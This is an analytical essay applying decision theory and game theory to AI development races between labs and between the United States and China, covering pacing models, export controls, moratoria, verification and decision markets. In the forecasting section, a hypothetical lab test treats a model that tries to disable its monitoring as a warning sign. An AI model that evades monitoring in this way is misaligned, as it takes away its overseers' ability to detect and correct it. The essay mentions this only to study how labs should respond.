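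Skyrms proves that someone who is sure she will maximise expected utility after considering her evidence must also be sure that she will choose a ratifiable act. In the dominance game, such a lab therefore knows it will race. In the shared-disaster game, the result rules out neither choice, so the lab still has to form a view about its rival. Some decisions have no ratifiable option. For example, a lab that gained only by doing the opposite of its rival, but expected its rival always to match it, would regret either choice as soon as it made it.

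The test also connects individual decisions with game theory. Skyrms builds on the economist Robert Aumann, who showed in 1987 that players are at a correlated equilibrium if they start from the same probabilities and each is sure that all of them will maximise expected utility. In a correlated equilibrium, nobody wants to change how they respond to a signal. In the shared-disaster game, for instance, two labs could both slow if the evidence is alarming and both race if it isn't, and neither would gain by breaking that pattern alone. If the players already know what everyone will do, they are at a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only her own choice.

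### Solving for what the rival will do

So far the other lab's chance of slowing has been an input, but in game theory it is worked out by assuming that each lab chooses its best response to the other. The dominance game has one Nash equilibrium, in which both labs race. The shared-disaster game has two equilibria in which neither lab randomizes its choice. Both labs slow in one and race in the other.

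*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), published 12 days after Amodei's essay, presents a much richer model. It analyzes when two firms that care only about profit would pace themselves without government intervention.

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the total of its past speeds, and the frontier is the leading firm's capability. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research or in society's preparations, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. When the frontier is above it, both firms face a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The hazard stays the same or increases as the frontier gets further above the threshold.

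A firm's profit rises with its own capability at a rate *α* and falls as its rival's capability grows, at a smaller rate *β*. Profits therefore rise if both firms advance together, but a firm's profit rises faster if it advances alone. Both firms discount future profits.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader may stop and wait for it. When they are level at the safety threshold, both advance at speed *g* and so stay on it. Which patterns are stable depends on the "effective hazard". This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same as it is under the actual, changing hazard.

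| Effective hazard | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Only racing |
| Between the two limits, or equal to either | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Only pacing |

A firm that races instead of pacing gains 1 − *g* in speed. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) than if both pace. When the hazard is smaller than this difference, both firms earn more by racing, so they have no reason to pace.

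The upper limit concerns a firm whose rival will race whatever it does. Racing raises that firm's profit growth by (1 − *g*)*α* compared with pacing. If the hazard exceeds this amount, a leader would rather wait at the threshold for a while, out of danger, even though its rival is catching up, so constant racing by both firms is unstable.

In one example, Fudenberg and Koh set *α* to 2, *β* to 1, *g* to one half and the discount rate to 3, which makes the limits 0.5 and 1. If the hazard is a constant *λ* whenever the frontier is above the threshold, then per unit of current profit, pacing together is worth 1 / (3 − 0.5) = 0.4 and racing together is worth 1 / (2 + *λ*).

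| Hazard *λ* | Both pace | Both race | What is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.417 | Only racing |
| 0.6 | 0.400 | 0.385 | Both |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Both |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | Only pacing |

The middle rows have the same structure as the shared-disaster game. Both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about just by slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a firm has a small lead over a rival that always races, and the effective hazard is 0.9. The leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows until the rival catches up and then races again, compared with 0.3448 if it races throughout.

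In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater danger makes restraint easier to sustain. Tan found the opposite because he assumed that the rival would deploy if the first player waited, so waiting could not prevent the disaster. In their model, the danger depends on the most advanced firm, so the leader can prevent the disaster for a time by pausing. The disagreement is about whether a leader's pause would keep the world safe for long enough to be worth losing some of its lead.

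Faster safety progress also favours pacing, because it reduces the speed firms gain by racing instead. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75 in the example, the limits fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and a hazard of 0.6 moves from the middle region to the one where only pacing is stable. Patience favours pacing too if the hazard increases as the frontier gets further ahead, because patient firms give more weight to the greater danger later in a race.

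But even the pacing pattern doesn't always lead to pacing. If the frontier is already far above the safety threshold, the leader loses too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so it keeps racing. Pausing then also leaves the firms exposed to danger from models they have already built. A slowdown that would have been stable earlier can therefore stop being stable if the firms delay it.

Unlike a Savage-style table, the analysis lets a rival's speed depend on what the firm does. Each firm takes its rival's strategy as fixed, but that strategy is a rule for responding to events, so it serves as a dependency hypothesis. When two patterns are stable, the model doesn't give the probability of either one, so a lab in the middle region still needs evidence about which pattern its rival is following.

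### Threats and hidden capabilities

Because firms can respond to one another, they can sometimes escape the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each firm will pace as long as the other does, and race forever once the other stops pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that, when the hazard never exceeds the upper limit, this threat can sustain permanent pacing if and only if pacing together is worth at least as much to each firm as racing together.

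The threat works only if the other lab notices cheating soon enough. Suppose the labs in the dominance game play it every month, and each month's score is worth 10 percent less to them than the previous month's. A cheating lab gets 90 a month instead of 80 until its rival notices, and 50 a month after that. Cheating leaves the lab worse off overall if its rival notices within 13 months, and better off if the rival takes longer.

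Labs may have internal models that are well ahead of their public ones. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag between developing a capability and deploying it. A rival sees the capability only when it is deployed, which is also when it starts to bring profits and danger. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead that it keeps even if its rival then races too.

The formula gives the longest lag at which pacing can be an equilibrium. In the example above, the unit of time is how long a racing firm needs to multiply its profit by about 7.4 while its rival stands still. The longest lag is 0.09 units if the hazard is 0.6 and about 0.61 units if it is 0.9. If the hazard is below 0.5, no lag is short enough, and if it is 1 or more, pacing can be an equilibrium at any lag. But when capabilities are hidden, racing by both firms is always an equilibrium too, however great the danger.

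Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through embedded evaluators like those Amodei proposes. Besides making one lab safer, such evaluators could give its rivals a reason to slow down.

That requires the rivals to trust the evaluators. Karpf points out that supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose large fines. He expects evaluators who earn a fraction of what Anthropic's staff do would end up applying for jobs at the company. If he is right, a rival should not put much weight on their reports unless the law makes the evaluators independent.

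The model also leaves out much that would matter in practice. It has only two firms, and both know how dangerous the frontier is. Safety improves at the same rate whatever the firms do, though Amodei's main argument for pacing is that labs would use the time for alignment research. The firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

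### Why labs race

Gan tries to measure what drives the race. In his model, if three labs race at full speed, the last stage of development takes 18 months and carries an assumed 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If the labs all followed a rule that maximised their joint payoff, that stage would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6 percent.

He asks how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the danger before a lab accepted it. He measures the danger as cumulative hazard, which adds up the risk over time, and counts a reduction of 0.01 as 1 percent. Under the common rule, the industry accepts a month's delay if it reduces cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percent. A racing lab requires a reduction of about 8.3 percent, 33 times as much.

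| Reason for a racing lab to refuse a month's delay | Contribution |
|---|---|
| It prefers profits sooner | 0.25% |
| It counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds | 0.5% |
| A head start improves its chance of commercial leadership | 7.5% |

The last reason, which Gan calls the contest, appears to be by far the strongest. In his model, a lab that is a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the commercial prize, compared with one in three if all three are level. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the modeled risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule.

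But the contest's share of the gap depends on which reason one removes first. If the contest continued but each lab instead counted all the hazard its research adds, the risk would fall to 33 percent, and the contest would account for only 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest's share is about 65 percent. The two reasons reinforce each other, because a lab that counts only a third of the danger needs only a third as much private benefit to justify hurrying.

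The result also depends on the assumed danger. If full-speed development carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the contest's average share falls to 44 percent. Gan didn't observe how strongly the market rewards a head start. He chose the strength that would make labs put half their computing power into capability research. His figures therefore show how strong the contest would have to be to explain that allocation, given everything else he assumes. If the race took less than about 13 months, no strength would produce it.

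His model also estimates what one lab could achieve alone. If it cut research to the tiny share of its computing power that the common rule sets, its rivals would cut their own shares from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk would fall from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what the common rule would achieve. The causal rule counts this kind of influence on rivals, but their response explains only a small part of the reduction. Gan assumes that each lab causes a third of the danger when all three go at the same speed, so the risk would still fall to about 61 percent if the rivals did not slow at all.

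Anthropic's warning that pausing alone could make the world less safe assumes that careless rivals would become more dangerous if a careful lab dropped out. Gan's result doesn't test that warning, because every lab in Gan's model spends the same fixed share on safety.

Gan also finds that labs would slow to the common rule's pace if they all published their capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance every lab's frontier, so each would take into account all the danger its research added. Actual open releases are far from this ideal because they come after a delay, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can use what the labs publish.

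### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic signed with four of its rivals and the chipmaker Nvidia, followed on September 29, 17 days after Amodei's essay. According to Gan, it asks each company for four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
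- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to oversee what the others find

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly on safety standards. The accord is voluntary, though its text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

Gan predicts that the accord will make the race safer but will not slow it, because each lab would gain as much from extra speed as before. The race might even speed up. If audits led every lab to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the labs in his model would also raise the share used for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, taking the extra computing power from what they use to serve customers. If audits instead made safety research 25 percent more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent at the old speed, but because the labs would speed up,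 it would fall only to 66 percent.

Gan also concludes that a voluntary promise to slow down would not hold. But the labs in his model choose a research share once and keep it, so they can't punish a rival that breaks its promise. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can punish rivals, which is why they may be able to pace themselves without a law. If real labs can watch one another and respond quickly, Gan's conclusion is too pessimistic.

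The accord does little to create those conditions. It doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, so a lab could race in secret without its rivals learning of it from an auditor. It also sets no limit on speed, so a rival that did find out would have no agreed standard for calling it cheating. Companies could negotiate such a limit at the regular meetings, but Gan notes that even meetings to set safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. An agreement among competitors to slow product development would probably raise more, which is one reason Amodei thinks the companies need the government's help.

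## A government choosing between racing a rival state and seeking an agreement

A government can make it legal for its AI companies to slow down together, but companies abroad may carry on. For the United States, the main rival is China. Some Americans want to keep racing, some want to slow down first in the hope that China will follow, and some want to offer China a deal. They disagree partly about how dangerous AI is and whether China would respond to anything the United States did. As in the arms example, using the same probabilities for every act can give the wrong answer if the rival responds.

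The table below gives invented value scores for the United States. If the United States makes the offer, it continues at nearly full speed unless China agrees to slow down too.

| Act | China races | China holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 40 | 60 |
| Slow down first | 30 | 80 |
| Offer to slow down if China does | 38 | 80 |

Suppose China has a 5 percent chance of holding back, whatever the United States does. Racing then scores 0.95 × 40 + 0.05 × 60 = 41, slowing first scores 32.5 and the offer scores 40.1, so racing is best.

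Now suppose China is more likely to hold back if the United States moves first, and let *p* be the chance that it does so after that move. Slowing first scores 30 + 50*p*, which is more than 41 when *p* is above 22 percent. Making the offer scores 38 + 42*p*, which is more than 41 when *p* is above about 7 percent. A government should make the offer if it thinks doing so would make Chinese restraint at least three percentage points more likely.

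An accident that frightened both governments would have a different effect, because it would make China more likely to hold back even if the United States raced. If China were then equally likely to hold back whether the United States raced or slowed, slowing first would be better than racing only if that likelihood were above one in three.

### Keeping the lead

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, defends racing. He agrees with President Trump that whoever wins AI wins, and sees two ways to win: publishing the open-weight model that everyone else builds on, or reaching superintelligence first. He thinks Amodei's proposals threaten both, and that China already leads in open models. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also wants American labs to keep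 their lead, which he considers the best defence against cyberattacks that use Chinese models.

The argument that China will race whatever happens treats its conduct as a fixed state. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American Enterprise Institute has supported this argument by citing the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. This shows that a major Chinese company is racing, but Alibaba made its plan while American companies were racing too, so the plan is weak evidence of what China would do if they slowed down.

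Chinese leaders say they want to cooperate. When Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi gives up little by calling for restraint, and a country that is behind has an obvious interest in persuading the country ahead to slow down. Still, a Chinese official who heard Trump might put the chance that the United States holds back at 5 percent, and conclude from a similar table that China should race.

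Racing can also change what China does. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to an overwhelming American lead. He cites a 2025 warning from the research group FP Analytics that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American projects before the advantage became permanent. The 40 for racing against a racing rival should reflect that danger.

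Bauschard also complains that people rarely explain what it means to lead. China could be ahead in robotics or manufacturing while the United States has the best models, and a lead in models may disappear with the next release. He thinks a lead matters when it changes what one country can do to the other. In the table, the United States loses 10 units by falling behind if it slows first and China races. If it lost only 2, slowing first would score the same as the offer and would also need only a 7 percent chance of Chinese restraint.

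### Seeking coordination while keeping export controls

Amodei wants the United States to negotiate with China from a position of strength. In the passage that Bauschard criticises, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed down more, he argues, those projects could pull ahead, take the risks that American companies are trying to avoid, and perhaps give China military dominance. In November, Amodei said the international part of his plan was to seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

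He treats China's capacity as something the United States can reduce, and leaves open whether China would agree to slow down. Until it agrees, he assumes it will keep racing. Limiting the slowdown to the length of the American lead seems safe if China keeps its current pace, but not if it speeds up. If the United States is 12 months ahead and China responds to the slowdown by working 20 percent faster, China would catch up in 12 / 1.2 = 10 months, so the United States could safely slow down by only 10 months.

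Lifland has a more basic objection. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. If so, the United States can't get enough time by using up its lead, and will probably need an agreement with China.

### The two effects of export controls

Export controls on advanced chips reduce how much computing power China can use, but give it a stronger reason to make its own chips.

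Anthropic has emphasised the effect of export controls on capacity. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before a Senate committee, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic says democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and credits both innovation and export controls. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, so it also has a commercial interest in the controls.

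China can buy Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, the H200, with a licence. But according to AsiaOne, Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. If he is right, the controls still limit China even though it has begun to replace American chips. The low orders don't show how much of that effort the controls caused, since China might want its own chips anyway.

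On November 16, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again. The new restrictions also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese organisations can rent computing power.

Whether the controls help may depend on when AI becomes dangerous. Suppose China would have 100 units of computing power this year without controls, growing by 30 percent a year. With controls, it would have only 50 units, but its efforts to catch up would raise the growth rate to 60 percent. China would then have less computing power under the controls for about three years and four months, and more after that. On these invented figures, someone who expects AI to become dangerous within two years should favour the controls, but someone who expects it to take ten should worry about them.

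The controls could also make an agreement less likely. China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes how the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, then assembled three researchers who argued that Amodei wanted both cooperation and containment. One, Xiang Ligang, objected that Amodei accepts the need to cooperate with China but also wants to restrict its chips, computing power and models.

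Chinese negotiators might accept more than these public statements suggest. Less than two weeks later, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI even though the controls remained in place. But the talks did not require China to accept a permanently weaker position.

To include this effect in the calculation, suppose the controls add 3 units to each score in the "China races" column, because they make China a weaker rival. A refused offer then scores 41. If China would have a 20 percent chance of accepting the offer without the controls, the offer scores 38 + 42 × 0.2 = 46.4. With the controls, it scores 41 + 39*p*, so keeping them is worthwhile only if *p*, the chance of acceptance, stays above about 14 percent.

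The United States could instead use the threat of restrictions to bargain. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be prepared to threaten China with throttling, which it would give up in exchange for a mutual deal on pacing. Such a threat gives China more reason to agree, whereas restrictions that would stay in force even after a deal don't, because China would face them either way.

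A deal that gave up some of the American lead could therefore be better for the United States than one that preserved it. If the better terms for China raised the chance of acceptance from 5 to 10 percent but reduced the value of an agreement from 85 to 80, the offer's score would rise from 40.35 to 42.2, which would make it better than racing.

### Pausing first and negotiating

The AI Futures Project would have the US government pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that the United States is serious. Lifland says the government would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and he gives Plan A and Plan S as examples of a suitable deal.

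If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race to superintelligence regardless, the United States would switch to Plan B. It would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing to China, and would try to slow China down in other ways. The overall aim is to prevent anyone from building AI that could threaten humanity's existence until people know with high confidence how to build it safely.

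The plan assumes that China's conduct depends on what the United States does, at least until the talks have tested that assumption. In the table, the plan falls between slowing first and making an offer. The United States accepts some loss before it knows whether China will agree, but it can start again if China refuses. If a failed attempt scored 36, the plan would score 36 + 44*p*, where *p* is the probability that China agrees, and it would score higher than racing if *p* were above about 11 percent.

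Pausing first needs a better chance of success than making an offer does, because the United States would give up more by pausing. But that sacrifice may also make China more likely to agree. Chinese leaders could dismiss an offer as a trick to keep them talking, whereas by pausing, the United States would give up something valuable before they had promised anything.

The United States would also need to recognise when the talks had failed. A rival that intended to race could keep negotiating for as long as the pause lasted. If the United States waited too long, it would end up with the 30 for slowing first while China raced. It could reduce this danger by announcing in advance what progress it expected and by when.

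Recent talks provide little evidence of how China would respond to a pause. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to discuss the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release. But the dialogue included no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

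At the Shenzhen meeting, Trump and Xi also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent. He said that competition between the countries would not affect the agreement. The two governments can evidently agree on limits that don't affect the race, but they have not yet tested whether either would accept one that slows it.

The American government would also have to change its position before it could adopt the AI Futures plan. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails, because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

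### What verification has to deliver

The conditional offer is valuable only if the United States can tell whether China has kept its promise. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that China is willing to slow down, and that if it is unwilling, it will accept the offer anyway and race in secret. Without verification, the United States cannot tell these cases apart and slows down in both, so the offer scores 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 30 = 35, the same as slowing first.

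Suppose inspectors would catch secret racing with probability *v*, soon enough for the United States to recover and score 38. The offer then scores 35 + 7.2*v*, which beats racing only if *v* is above 83 percent. If China had a 20 percent chance of being willing, inspectors would need to catch only 16 percent of cheats, so a higher chance that China is willing can partly make up for weaker inspections, and vice versa.

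Verification also has to avoid false alarms. With willingness again at 10 percent, the offer would be worse than racing if inspectors wrongly accused an honest China more than about 29 percent of the time, even if they caught every cheat. China would have to be able to check the United States just as well, or its leaders would have little reason to agree.

Anthropic itself has doubts about whether this is possible soon. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company's warning that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Chips and electricity have many ordinary uses. A country that secretly continued while others paused could take the lead. Anthropic points out that monitoring for nuclear missiles took decades to build, and says there isn't that much time for AI.

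The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* also recommends that governments start early. It argues that coordination among democracies can't be enough if AI is as dangerous as Amodei says, and proposes a process at the UN General Assembly to work out verification before the next major advance. It calls for negotiators to learn from arms control and design methods that work between rivals who don't trust each other. This work would be useful even before China agreed to anything, because better verification methods make a conditional offer more attractive.

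### When self-interest favours a moratorium

In May 2026, Roussel and colleagues published a mathematical model of whether a moratorium on superintelligence could be in a state's own interest. Two states each choose to race or pause. A state gets a payoff of 1 if it wins the race safely. If its rival wins safely, it gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when *W* is 1 and as much as the winner when *W* is 0.

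If the winner loses control of its superintelligence, both states lose *C*. *C* can be much greater than 1, since a catastrophe may be far worse than losing the race. A winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of losing control, and a winner that paused has none. The 15 percent is loosely based on surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely about the risk.

When both states make the same choice, the one with greater capability is more likely to win. Technological uncertainty, written *σ*, determines how much capability and speed affect the result. If one state races while the other pauses, racing multiplies its odds of winning by *k* = e^(0.15/*σ*), which is about 4.5 when *σ* is 0.1 and 2.1 when *σ* is 0.2. For evenly matched states with *σ* at 0.1, racing against a paused rival raises the chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent.

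The table shows a state's expected payoffs in that case when *W* is 1 and *C* is 5.

| Act | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| Race | 0.08 | −0.33 |

Each state does best by matching the other's choice. The game has the same structure as the shared-disaster game between companies. A state should pause if it thinks its rival is more than about 20 percent likely to pause.

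The model also shows how large *C* must be for pausing to be worthwhile. Let *P* be a state's chance of winning when both states make the same choice.

*The state pauses if its rival pauses when:* C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − 1/k) × (1 − P) − 1

*The state pauses even if its rival races when:* C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15) × (k − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

Evenly matched states have the same limits as each other, which are approximately:

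| Winner's advantage *W* | Uncertainty *σ* | Only racing is stable if *C* is below | Only pausing is stable if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two limits, both mutual racing and mutual pausing are stable, so the result depends on whether the states trust each other. Both limits are lower when the winner gains a smaller advantage. They are also lower when uncertainty is greater, because racing then gives a state less control over who wins.

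A gap in capability can produce a different result, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. Suppose *W* is 1, *σ* is 0.1, and one state's lead gives it an 88 percent chance of winning when both make the same choice. If *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, but the other state races because racing gives it the best chance of overtaking. If *C* is above 3.6, both pause.

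This complicates the case for export controls. The lead makes the stronger state much more willing to pause than it would be if the states were evenly matched. But the weaker state will pause in return only if *C* is above 3.6, up from 1.6. If the United States widens its lead so that it can slow down safely, it might therefore make China less willing to do the same.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger. They cite public warnings from researchers, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the UK's Bletchley summit that year. But the leaders who would have to agree may not share this view. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

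One unworried government could be enough to prevent a moratorium. If evenly matched states had the values in the first row of the limits table, and the United States thought *C* was 1 while China thought it was 5, the United States would race no matter what China did, and China's best response would be to race too. Roussel and colleagues leave differences in belief to later work.

The model's moratorium is also less strict than the word suggests. Even when both states pause, one of them eventually wins the prize, so "pausing" is closer to developing superintelligence slowly and with perfect safety. A real moratorium that postponed the benefits for decades would be worth less to a state, particularly one whose leaders wanted results while in office. And because each state chooses only once, the model can't represent a plan to pause, negotiate and resume if the talks fail.

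### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states could restrain one another without an agreement. If one state sought overwhelming superiority in AI, its rivals could sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and ultimately with strikes on its data centres. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state that expected sabotage would have less to gain from racing.

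Suppose Chinese sabotage would leave the United States with a score of 0. If the chance of Chinese restraint stays at 5 percent, racing scores 41 without the threat of sabotage, and slowing first scores 32.5. The United States would therefore do better to slow down if racing carried more than about a 21 percent chance of sabotage, even though China would still be very likely to race.

The main objection is that states may not be able to tell when a rival's AI project has become dangerous. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a dangerous training run can look like an ordinary one, and important progress may come from research that outsiders can't see. A state that waits for clear evidence may act too late, while one that acts on weak evidence may start a war by attacking a project that posed no threat.

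Mistakes by China would also weaken the United States' reason to slow down. If racing carried a 30 percent chance of sabotage, it would score 28.7. But if slowing first also carried a 15 percent chance that China would mistake the slowdown for secret racing and respond with sabotage, it would score only 27.6, and the United States would race. For the threat of sabotage to restrain the race, each state would need much of the same information that a negotiated agreement requires, and would have to collect it without the other's cooperation.

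## Estimating how a strategy changes the probabilities

With the invented figures for the United States and China, slowing down first is better than racing only if it raises the chance of Chinese restraint above 22 percent. That threshold is simple to calculate, but the chance itself is much harder to estimate because nobody can observe China's response to both choices. A lab has the same difficulty estimating how its rivals would react to a pause.

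### Forecasts conditional on a choice

The obvious method is to ask a forecaster how likely a catastrophe is if the decision maker pauses and if they don't. *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, a blog post from FutureSearch, a company that makes an AI forecaster, gives an example of how this can go wrong. When asked, Claude Opus 5 gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause more than $1 billion of damage if the United States legislated a pause in frontier training before the end of 2026, and an 8 percent chance if it didn't.

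It gave these answers because it reasoned that Congress would pass such a law so quickly only after a severe shock, which would also make large damages more likely, not because it considered a pause dangerous. It put the chance of such a law at only 1.5 percent. A senator who took the two numbers as effects of a pause would vote against the pause for a bad reason.

A lab's own decision can produce the same pattern. Suppose a lab's tests have a 20 percent chance of revealing a warning sign, such as a model that tries to disable its monitoring. The lab pauses 90 percent of the time if the sign appears and 10 percent of the time if it doesn't. The table gives invented figures for the risk of catastrophe.

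| Act | Warning sign (0.2) | No warning sign (0.8) | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 50% | 10% | 18% |
| Pause | 30% | 5% | 10% |

Pausing lowers the risk whether or not the sign appears. The lab's decision does not affect the sign, so the causal rule uses the same column probabilities in both rows. Under this rule, pausing is better by 8 percentage points.

A forecaster who can't see the test results will give very different numbers. The lab pauses in 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26 percent of cases, and the sign is present in 0.18 / 0.26 = 69 percent of those. The risk given a pause is 0.69 × 30 + 0.31 × 5, or about 22 percent. When the lab continues, the sign is present less than 3 percent of the time, and the risk is about 11 percent. Both forecasts are accurate, but a lab that chose whichever option had the lower forecast would continue.

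A conditional forecast is evidential by definition, because it gives the probability of an outcome given the news that someone has chosen an act. Here, a pause is evidence that a bad outcome is more likely, as arming was for the government with hidden hardliners. A lab that has seen its own test results can avoid mistaking this evidence for an effect of pausing by comparing its options within the column for those results. The risk of this mistake is greatest when a decision maker relies on forecasters who know less than it does.

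Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, distinguishes the probability of an outcome after observing an act, P(y | x), from its probability after intervening to bring the act about, P(y | do(x)). People who based decisions on the observational probability would avoid doctors to reduce their chance of being seriously ill, and would tamper with barometers to prevent storms. Doctors who used it might recommend a drug to men and to women but not to patients who hadn't disclosed their gender. This drug example is a case of Simpson's paradox, and so are the warning-sign figures. Pausing looks better with the sign and without it, but worse to someone who doesn't know whether the sign appeared.

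Pearl thinks that modern causal models have settled which probability a decision maker should use. According to the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour suggest that everyone should use Jeffrey's formula, and that evidential and causal theorists disagree only about whether to treat the act as an intervention. If the lab's pause is an intervention, it is no evidence about the warning sign, so Jeffrey's formula also gives 10 and 18 percent.

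### Decision markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so the price serves as a forecast. In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed running a separate market for each option a decision maker is considering. If a lab paused, traders in the "continue" market would get their money back. Hanson calls government by this method futarchy.

The blogger Dynomight objects in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that these markets measure correlation. Suppose traders think Tesla would do slightly better without Elon Musk, but have heard that the chair of its board may want to destroy him. Her firing him would mean the rumour was probably true, and she might go on to damage the company. Traders would therefore expect a lower share price if she fired Musk, even though they think his departure would itself raise it. An earlier post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*,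 makes the same point with an invented case in which one hidden fact affects both an American election and the risk of a nuclear attack.

Letting the market make the decision doesn't necessarily help. In another of Dynomight's examples, coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B has a 59 percent chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. The organisers will flip whichever coin has the higher price and refund trades on the other. Traders who expect to find out which kind coin B is before the market closes should pay more for it than for coin A, because they will get their money back if it always lands tails. When Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market, traders bid coin B far above coin A.

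Hanson replies in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that the bias arises only when the decision depends on something learned after traders set a price. He proposes holding a market just before each possible decision time, with waiting as one of the options. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he also recommends letting insiders trade. If staff who had seen the warning sign could trade, the forecasts would move to 30 percent for pausing and 50 percent for continuing.

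A prediction market would be awkward for an AI lab to use. A lab that keeps its test results secret is unlikely to let employees trade on them, and nobody could collect winnings after a global catastrophe. A market might work better for a smaller question, such as whether a rival will delay its next model.

Traders may also try to steer the decision. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues imagine a manager who will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The markets give developer A a 60 percent chance and developer B an 80 percent chance. An expert who thinks the right figures are 70 and 80 can earn money only by correcting the figure for A, and only if the manager hires A, so she gains by pretending that B is incompetent.

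Chen and colleagues prove that a market can reward honest forecasts in general only if every act has some chance of happening. The market must also pay more for forecasts about unlikely acts. If the manager has a 2 percent chance of hiring B, the market could multiply the payoffs for B by 50. The organiser's largest possible loss grows without limit as that chance approaches zero.

### Turning a forecast into an effect

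One remedy is to ask for forecasts that depend on what the decision maker will know. The lab would ask for one forecast for each combination of act and test result, and would get the four numbers in the table. This requires the forecaster to know about everything that influences both the decision and the risk. If managers sometimes pause because of private hunches that are often right, the forecasts will still make pausing look more dangerous than it is.

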